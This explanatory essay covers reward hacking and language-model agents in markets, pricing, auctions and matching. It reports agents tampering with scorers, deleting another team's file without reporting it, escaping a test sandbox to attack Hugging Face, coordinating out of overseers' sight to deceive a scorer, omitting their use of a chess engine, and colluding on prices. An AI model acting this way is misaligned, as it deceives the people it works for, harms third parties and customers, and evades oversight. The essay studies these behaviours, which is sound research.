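Lenat had to understand the game to guide Eurisko, but reinforcement learning needs only a score. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

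A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose a boat that heads for the finish scores 100 points and one that turns back for the targets scores 120. At first the program steers almost at random and turns back in 1% of races. After each batch of races, the learning algorithm makes each choice more common in proportion to the points it earned, so the odds of turning back grow by a fifth with every batch. The program turns back in more than half of its races after 26 batches and in more than 99% after 51.

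The algorithm learns to circle just as it would learn a better way to take a corner. Once the agent has circled by chance a few times, the points it earns reinforce the behavior. People rarely find such tricks because they know what a race is for and don't spend hours experimenting with driving in circles.

Joel Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of similar stories about digital evolution, in which a computer copies the best-scoring programs with random changes. In one, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. A winning program placed some of its pieces very far away, and its opponents ran out of memory representing the board, crashed, and forfeited the game.

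Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as writing software. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that developers must design these tasks carefully, or the model will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This is usually called reward hacking. In the 2026 experiment *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model on many tasks whose scoring it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and its bad behaviour spread beyond those tasks.

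### How often language model agents cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, with each rate averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan counted tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

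| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. The tendency to cheat doesn't simply grow with ability, since some of the most capable models cheat least and Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

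Another set of tests found higher rates for some earlier models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave five models cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat. It counted it as cheating when a model left the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a report in Chinese, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475. Models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for the answer. These are minimum figures, because AISI used a language model to look for cheating and it will have missed some. Asking the models themselves is no substitute for checking their behaviour, because they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model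 the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

How often models try to cheat depends heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one coding test. Its successor, Opus 4.7, tried to cheat in 9.1% of AISI's runs.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a game against a strong chess program would test "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, and Astra used no engine in any of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the difference from 20 out of 20 is large.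 For a model trained to use tools, "your ability" could include the tools available to it. The rule-maker could close this loophole by stating an assumption that a human player would have taken for granted.

### Cheating that spreads

Clear rules do not always stop agents from using unintended strategies. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of one another's work.

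When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each entry "accepted" if it had passed the tests. The record was empty in the first round, yet 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

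A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and used several models.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see one.

A record like this could spread cheating by making it seem permitted or by showing agents how to do it. Vaid found evidence of both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, so approval matters. But copying remained far above 7%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the agents who then saw them still cheated, so rejecting a trick in public also shows other agents how to do it.

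Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No entry carried a label. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings that the test was faulty. Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved a cheat. In a smaller experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

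The habit of cheating doesn't last long without a reminder. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results for Claude show how much another model's behaviour might differ.

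Conitzer and Sandholm imagined an expert who writes one program for many voters to copy. Vaid's agents only needed to see what had worked for someone else, without an expert's help. Many mechanisms reveal that information by publishing winning bids, completed trades or leaderboards.

### Working for the owner or against them

Eurisko did what Lenat wanted but caused problems for the organisers. Vaid's cheating agents harmed whoever had asked for the code, who would receive a program that passed its tests but gave wrong answers. In a bug bounty, an agent that sends a company 1,000 doubtful reports may be doing what its owner wants. But if the owner asked it to confirm each flaw first and it faked the results, it is cheating its owner, who could lose a deposit or a good reputation.

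Owners want to avoid agents that deceive them, so developers can expect to sell more by fixing that problem. Nobody has the same commercial reason to fix an agent that makes money for its owner by exploiting a flaw in the rules, so the rule-makers have to find the flaw themselves.

Cheating rates are therefore more useful to someone choosing an agent than to someone writing rules for other people's agents. A consulate can't infer from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate whether the model would refuse to book every visa appointment if its owner asked it to. A more faithful agent might even book them more reliably. The two problems can also occur together. The agent that deleted another team's file freed up the space its user wanted, but few users would have approved of the method.

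### From test environments to real institutions

A coding problem with a deliberately broken test differs greatly from a stock exchange or a tax office. Vaid's agents could not pass honestly, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat at work. A program learning a boat race can also fail a million times without consequence. Real institutions punish people, change their rules, and sometimes refuse a result that complies with the rules as written, much as the Traveller organisers refused a third entry from Lenat.

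But this behaviour has already extended beyond tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

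Reports also come from everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which a language model classified 217 as reward hacking. About 79% of all the incidents did little or no lasting damage. Nobody has verified the complaints, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well. They still show that users encounter reward hacking even when nobody has set up a test to provoke it.

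The test results should carry over best to settings where an agent gets clear feedback, a condition Schneier pointed out. Exchanges, advertising auctions, blockchains and booking pages show the result within seconds, whereas a ruling on a tax scheme may take years, and a failed scheme may bring a penalty. A language model that proposes tax schemes will learn which ones work only as fast as officials and courts rule on them, unless somebody builds a simulated tax office for it to practise on.

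## Independent decisions: pricing and bidding programs that keep prices high without agreeing

An online shop can change a price in the morning, count its sales by the evening and look up what its rivals charge. A pricing program can use this quick feedback to learn by trial and error, and it may learn to stop undercutting the shop's rivals.

Competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, but it generally allows a firm to charge a high price in the expectation that its rivals will do the same. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that tacit collusion between programs would therefore escape the usual policy, which targets explicit agreements.

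### Two petrol stations

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each chooses a high or a low price every morning. If both choose high, each earns £100 a day. If both choose low, each earns £60. If only one chooses low, it takes many of the other's customers and earns £130, while the other earns £30. On any given day, a station earns more by choosing low whatever its rival does, so two stations that competed for only one day would both choose low.

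But these stations compete every day. Suppose each uses a strategy economists call a grim trigger, charging the high price until the other cuts, and then the low price forever. A station that cuts gains £30 today and loses £40 on every later day. If a pound tomorrow is worth δ pounds today, keeping the high price is worth 100/(1 − δ) and cutting it is worth 130 + 60δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is at least as good when δ is at least 3/7 (about 0.43).

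A milder threat can also keep prices high. If both stations charge the low price for one day after a cut and then go back to the high price, the station that cut gains £30 and loses £40 a day later, so cutting doesn't pay when δ is above 0.75. Most firms lose almost nothing by waiting a day for their money, so their δ is close to 1.

If the rival took a week to notice the cut, the station that made it would gain £210 before the punishment began. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes removes nearly all of that gain.

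The owners lack a way to coordinate. Charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium, and they can't work out from the arithmetic which equilibrium to expect, how high to set the price or how long to punish. People usually have to talk to settle these questions, which is why the law looks for an agreement. Programs might settle them by trial and error.

### Programs that learn to punish

Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a number for every action in every situation, which estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action. After each round it updates one number:

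new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose δ is 0.95, α is 0.15, and a petrol station's program estimates that cutting its price and keeping it high are each worth £2,000. It cuts and earns £130. The rival retaliates, and the best estimate in this new situation is only £1,200. The estimate for cutting falls to 0.85 × 2,000 + 0.15 × (130 + 0.95 × 1,200), or about £1,890, so keeping the price high now looks better. The program often chooses at random at first, so that it tries every option, and does so less over time.

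Calvano and colleagues set two such programs against each other in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.93. The programs chose among 15 prices and stored only both prices from the last round, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate.

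Depending on how the programs learned and experimented, their profits were between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. Profits were lower with three or four firms but stayed well above the competitive level.

High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues checked this by removing the conditions that make punishment work. Programs without memory, which can't punish, earned little more than the competitive profit. With δ at 0.35, the score fell to 0.16, and rounding in the list of prices could account for most of what remained. In the setting they examined most closely, both programs learned a best response to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average they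 fell short of the attainable payoff by only about 0.2%.

The weakness of the experiment is that the programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, though. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals it had not trained against.

### Petrol stations in Germany

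Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports the main finding of a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software only helped stations understand their customers, a lone adopter should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the programs were affecting each other. But stations chose when to adopt, and some other local change at the same time may have raised margins.

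Programs can also raise prices without learning to punish anyone. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay in which a seller with faster pricing software than its rivals raised prices for all of them. A slow firm gains little from a price cut that a fast rival will match at once.

### Bidders that stay low

In an auction, bidders collude by bidding low. Overture's autobidders outbid each other by a cent at a time until one stopped, but programs that learn can settle at low bids instead. In *Artificial intelligence and auction design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders settled at low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

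Suppose an item is worth £10 to each of two programs, and one bids £1. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the other program gains £8 by bidding £2 but only £1 by bidding £9, so it has a reason to bid just above its rival. After experimenting with other bids, both programs can return to low ones. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the rival's bid, £2 and £9 both win at a price of £1, so the program has no reason to choose the lower bid. If it bids £9, its rival would have to pay £9 to win.

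Telling bidders the bid they needed to beat made the first-price auctions more competitive. Suppose a program bids £3 for an item worth £10 to it and loses. If it receives no other information, it can update only its estimate for £3. If it also receives the winning bid of £5, it can calculate that bidding £6 would have gained £4, so it doesn't have to discover the profitable higher bid by chance.

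Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found a similar effect in pricing in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). When two conventional learning programs each used the rival's price to work out what they would have earned at every other price, they reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. Pairs in which each program learned only from its own results took a median of about 600,000 rounds.

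### Language models that avoid price wars

A language model needs no training period in the market because its training text already covers a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program.

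Both versions of the instructions told the agent to put long-run profit first. The first added that it shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. In 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the first version also answered that a lower price sells more, so the versions differed in emphasis rather than in the information agents had. The results held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the agents behaved similarly in first-price auctions.

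Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with one of the warnings and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned a price war, so these warnings probably explain only part of why prices were high.

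The agents' retaliation was also mild. When a rival cut its price by $1, an agent with the first instructions cut its own by about 10 cents in the next round, and one with the second instructions cut by about 2 cents, according to figures that Garra (2026) reproduces in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

### Sellers who can talk

Two sellers kept prices high without communicating, but this seems to be harder for a larger group. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five selling agents and five buying agents trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message one another consistently asked for more than $90, and their prices grew more alike. Sellers who could not message one another stopped asking for more than $90 after the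 first ten rounds.

The messages had a clearer effect on sellers' asking prices than on the prices they received. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but there were only ten sessions of each kind, and the margins of error overlap. The buyers were also language models and could refuse an asking price.

The LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulation in which models from every major developer used a chat channel to set price floors, though their only instruction was to maximise profit. One agent proposed setting "all asks at 63 next cycle". Messages like that at least leave the sort of evidence that regulators look for when they enforce competition law.

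### How fragile is it?

Most experiments that produce high prices use two firms with identical programs, but few real markets are like this. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these conditions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two identical, patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one of them optimized only for the short term, the markup fell to 10%. In the petrol-station example, an owner who valued tomorrow's pound at 30p would likewise cut the price, whatever the other owner threatened.

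When one agent had less access to its rival's past prices, the figure fell to 7%, since an agent can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. Against a Q-learning program, the figure was between 2% and 8%. Three identical agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more. Pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one.

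Lee's experiment from October 2026 tests the same criticism with models from four companies. Four firms competed for 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each combination. Lee used the cheapest versions of the models, with little or no reasoning. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Models setting the four prices | Share of the extra monopoly profit earned | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
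|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT firms earned less than competitive firms because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits would mistake that market for a competitive one.

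Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Firms in mixed markets earned an average of 31% of the extra monopoly profit, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models competed mattered more. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, and both models almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds. Prices therefore tended to stay near the level they had reached by then, which was higher when Gemini was present. The effects for particular pairs are uncertain because none is statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

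Having more firms in a market also doesn't reliably keep prices down. Four Claude firms charged about 43% more than the competitive price, compared with 11% for the four DeepSeek-R1 agents of Keppo and colleagues. A long training period is no longer necessary either, since the Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 rounds. The objection about instructions is stronger. When Garra repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, the instructions that mentioned undercutting led to prices slightly below the competitive level. But it would not be unusual for an owner to ask a program to protect long-run profits.

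### High prices without punishment

Lee's results also raise doubt about whether these agents are colluding. Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if the threat of punishment holds them up. In the later rounds, after a rival undercut them, Gemini firms lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude firms only 18%. In the market they shared, DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and earned more than Gemini firms, which stayed at 1.85. Some of these agents seem instead to be missing profit they could earn by charging less.

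Customers pay the same high prices whether or not the programs have agreed on them, but prices that no program defends should last only until a rival undercuts them. Bichler and colleagues tested this by pairing a language model agent with a conventional learning program that took the agent's prices into account. The program stayed one or two price steps below the agent and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell.

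In their experiments, prices also depended heavily on what the agents could see. In a market where the cheaper of two firms takes every sale, theory predicts that firms competing only once will price close to cost. When agents saw the full history of both firms' prices, they kept prices far higher, and customers got 15% of the total gains from trade. Customers got 95% when the agents saw only a summary of their own results and changed their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds.

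In a second market, where the products differed slightly, hiding the rival's price removed about half of the price increase, and so did summarising the history. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely. Seeing the rival's price therefore helped language models keep prices above the competitive level, although it had helped conventional programs find that level. A regulator could hardly hide rivals' prices, because customers need to see prices to compare them.

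### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

Garra tested three remedies on the instructions that had led to high prices, with seven runs of each. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the agents' prices scored 0.57 without any remedy. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24.

The second remedy was a penalty. After each round, the simulation multiplied each firm's accumulated overcharge by a chance of detection, which rose with the average price, and deducted the result from the firm's profit. The score fell to 0.08, although the agents saw only their reduced profits, not the penalty formula. Garra could calculate the overcharge exactly because the demand formula was known. A real authority would have to estimate the competitive price, and an error would punish honest firms or let high prices pass.

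Adding a third seller whose prices varied at random around the old competitive price pushed the agents' prices below the competitive level for the new market. This was the strongest remedy, but it amounts to finding another competitor, which regulators already try to do.

Written prohibitions on collusion have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues found no reliable improvement from such an instruction. Their agents ran two firms that each made two products, and they colluded by having each firm concentrate on one product. A program that monitored the market and escalated from warnings to fines and suspension worked much better, cutting severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

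For sanctions to deter collusion, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. Each petrol station gains £40 a day by keeping to the high price, so if a regulator has a 5% chance of catching it on any day, the penalty has to be at least £800. A weakness of the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is that it measures collusion by how far the firms divided up the products, which is also what the monitor punished. Firms could improve their score by changing that pattern without making customers better off.

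Pressure from an owner can cancel the effect of a warning against collusion. In the metal market, the average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24 when Agrawal and colleagues told sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their licence if they colluded. The researchers then added a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that failed to keep healthy margins. With this threat, the price was about $96 whether or not there was an overseer.

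### Laws on shared pricing software

"Algorithmic collusion" covers several practices (Fisher, 2025). Recent American law deals mainly with competitors that use the same pricing service. If rival landlords give private data to one company and follow the rents it recommends, the company can coordinate the landlords even if they never speak to each other.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells such software to landlords, over this kind of information-sharing. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage can train its models on private data from competing landlords only if the data is at least a year old. That year, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates several owners. A broader California law, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting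 the algorithm's recommended prices.

Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the RealPage case. The support is indirect, because their experiment withheld a rival's past prices, which many shops display publicly, while RealPage collected data that landlords normally keep private.

None of these measures clearly reaches two shops that buy separate programs and use them to track each other's public prices. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* criticizes the debate for concentrating on data while businesses adopt models they steer with written instructions. A ban on instructions to collude would be easy to write, but it would not cover the agents of Fish and colleagues, which never received such instructions. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, took a stricter line in 2026, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance"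 and that a company has to understand how its pricing technology works.

Even if owners are held responsible, it is unclear which owner should be. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek firms it was paired with, because they charged slightly less and took more of the customers. Punishing whoever led prices up would therefore penalize the firm that gained least, while going after the largest gain would often penalize a firm that had only ever cut its price.

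## Language model agents acting for people in markets, matching and gig work

A pricing agent pursues only its owner's profit, whereas an agent that acts for a person has to learn what that person wants and then pursue it, often under rules that economists have tested only on people. It might report the person's preferences truthfully wherever theory says it should, make the same mistakes people make, or make different ones.

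### Three students and three schools

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are applying to three schools with one place each. Ana likes Lake best, then Hill, then Park. Ben and Cleo both like Hill best, then Lake, then Park. Hill gives priority to Ana, then Cleo, then Ben. Lake gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo. Park takes anyone.

Under deferred acceptance, the procedure that Shahidi and colleagues hope agents will make practical, schools hold places only provisionally.

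1. Ana applies to Lake, and Ben and Cleo apply to Hill. Hill holds Cleo and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Lake, which drops Ana in his favour.
3. Ana applies to Hill, which drops Cleo in her favour.
4. Cleo applies to Lake, which keeps Ben, so she goes to Park.

Ana ends up at Hill and Ben at Lake. Ben would also have got Lake if he had listed it first, so trying for Hill did him no harm. The procedure is strategy-proof for students because a rejection never hurts their chances at the next school.

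Boston's public schools used a rule that made each admission final. Under that rule, Lake in the example would admit Ana and Hill would admit Cleo in the first round, and Ben would find Lake full and get Park. He could have gotten into Lake by falsely listing it as his first choice.

Deferred acceptance has a drawback too, because Ana and Ben would both like to swap schools. Cleo briefly held a place at Hill, which pushed Ben out, and then lost it herself. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) cancels her claim to Hill and runs the procedure again, which places Ana at Lake and Ben at Hill. Another rule, top trading cycles, reaches the same result by looking for loops. Ana wants Lake, where Ben has first priority, and Ben wants Hill, where Ana has first priority, so they trade. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but under EADA a student can occasionally benefit from lying.

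### More truthful than people

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, June 2026) tested these four rules and a fifth, in which applicants choose in random order. Five agents, based on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each received a true ranking of five options and submitted a list that could differ from it. The agents knew everyone else's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

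| Rule | Can a lie pay? | Truthful agents | Truthful people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of choice | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | No | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

Agents and people can be compared most closely under deferred acceptance and EADA, where both groups had the same instructions and preferences. Theory predicts more truthful reporting under deferred acceptance, because only that mechanism guarantees that honesty is the best strategy. Agents fit this prediction, but people were more truthful under EADA.

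Under the Boston rule, many agents lied, and those who did usually got a school they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by being honest. Under EADA, agents' lies often backfired. Lying never helps under top trading cycles, but Gemini was generally less truthful under that rule than under EADA, which is another exception to the theory. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles than under EADA. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that agents may misunderstand complicated rules or reason too cleverly about them.

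Truthful reporting fell by about four percentage points on average when the instructions described a job market instead of a choice of schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same. The drop came mainly from GPT-5.2.

This is good evidence that agents can make an existing mechanism, deferred acceptance, work better. The mechanism also worked better than having the agents find partners by negotiating. When agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, at most 60% of the trials in any set of 100 produced a stable result, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better than those paired at random, and matched the mechanism in a few easy cases.

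Some agents named the procedure and its best strategy, neither of which was in the instructions, so they were partly recalling economics from their training text. They wouldn't have that advantage with a newly invented rule until somebody published an explanation of it. The experiment also gave each agent its owner's exact ranking, so it didn't test whether an agent could work out that ranking itself.

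### Making the safe choice easy to see

Parkes and Wellman had imagined AI as a nearly perfect economic agent. Parkes has since studied how to help agents that fall short of that. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions in which an item was worth between $0 and $49 to each of three agents. They used older models, such as GPT-4o, because stronger ones already bid almost truthfully.

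All four models bid too low, by between $0.50 and $5.30 on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too high. The agents' most common plan was to bid just below what the item was worth to them, to keep a profit. That makes sense in a first-price auction, but here it only risks losing the item.

An ascending clock auction has the same winner and price as a second-price auction, but the price rises in steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay or leave. Suppose an item is worth $30 to an agent and the clock shows $20. Leaving earns nothing, while staying until $30 can't lose money, so the agent doesn't have to predict its rivals' bids. Economists call such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof, meaning that at any point, the worst result of following the best strategy is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. With the clock, average errors shrank to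 between 10 cents and $1.20.

A sentence of explanation also helped. When the instructions for deferred acceptance added that a rejection only redirects an application, the share of school pairs that agents listed in the wrong order fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. In the sealed auction, telling agents that their bid decides whether they win, but not what they pay, cut the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompts to plan several rounds ahead or think about opponents' beliefs made play worse overall, so an owner who tells an agent to outthink its rivals may get worse results.

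The agents' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. The sentence about payment improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its principle. Another prompt raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43%, but the bids stayed about as bad as before. An owner therefore needs to check an agent's bids even when its explanation is sensible.

### Haggling by proxy

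Haggling has no strategy as safe as bidding truthfully in a second-price auction, so a weaker agent can cost its owner money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where agents based on its model Claude traded the belongings of 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers, bargained and closed deals without consulting the volunteers. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

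Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, as their agent. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

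Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus's and Haiku's deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's trades and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to show that nobody could tell the difference. These participants could at least compare the results of several markets, while a customer with one agent never sees what a better one would have got.

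Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. People who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell more or pay less, and their higher sale prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so results may differ in a more hostile market. The short interviews also had limits. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

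### When drivers' agents can read the rules

Gig workers often have to guess how a platform decides what work to offer them. An EU directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2026, requires platforms to explain their automated decisions in plain language. Platforms must state the main factors, how much each one matters and how a worker's behaviour affects the decisions. A language model can read these explanations and act on them.

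*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, October 2026) simulated 500 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan, with 52,461 requests based on taxi records from one day in March 2016. A cheap language model called Jev, which had passed a test of whether it understood the rules, made each driver's decisions and tried to maximise that driver's income.

Wang and Fielbaum compared two policies for deciding where a platform should pay idle drivers to move. The reactive policy chooses districts by how many requests the platform has just lost there. The anticipatory policy forecasts demand and pays for a move only when it should bring in more commission than it costs. The table shows what changed when the agents could read the rules.

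| Change per day | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation offers refused | From 78% to 25% | From 81% to 27% |
| Payments for relocation | +$3,430 | +$620 |
| Platform's commission | −$1,990 | +$950 |
| Platform's profit | −$5,420 (−3.7%) | +$330 (+0.2%) |
| Income of each driver | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

Before they knew the rules, many agents refused the payment and then drove to another district anyway, often one where the reactive policy was trying to send them. Drivers can pick up passengers on the way only if they move unpaid. The platform was getting much of this repositioning for free. Once the agents understood the offers, they accepted most of them, and the platform had to pay. It spent almost half of the extra money after 8 p.m., often to send drivers to districts where the evening rush was ending.

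The platform still earned 4.5% more than it would have from drivers who always obeyed. The loss may also depend on which model makes the decisions. In a small test with ten drivers and three districts, disclosure reduced the reactive policy's profit with Jev but increased it with Claude Haiku 5.5. The anticipatory policy's profit rose with both models.

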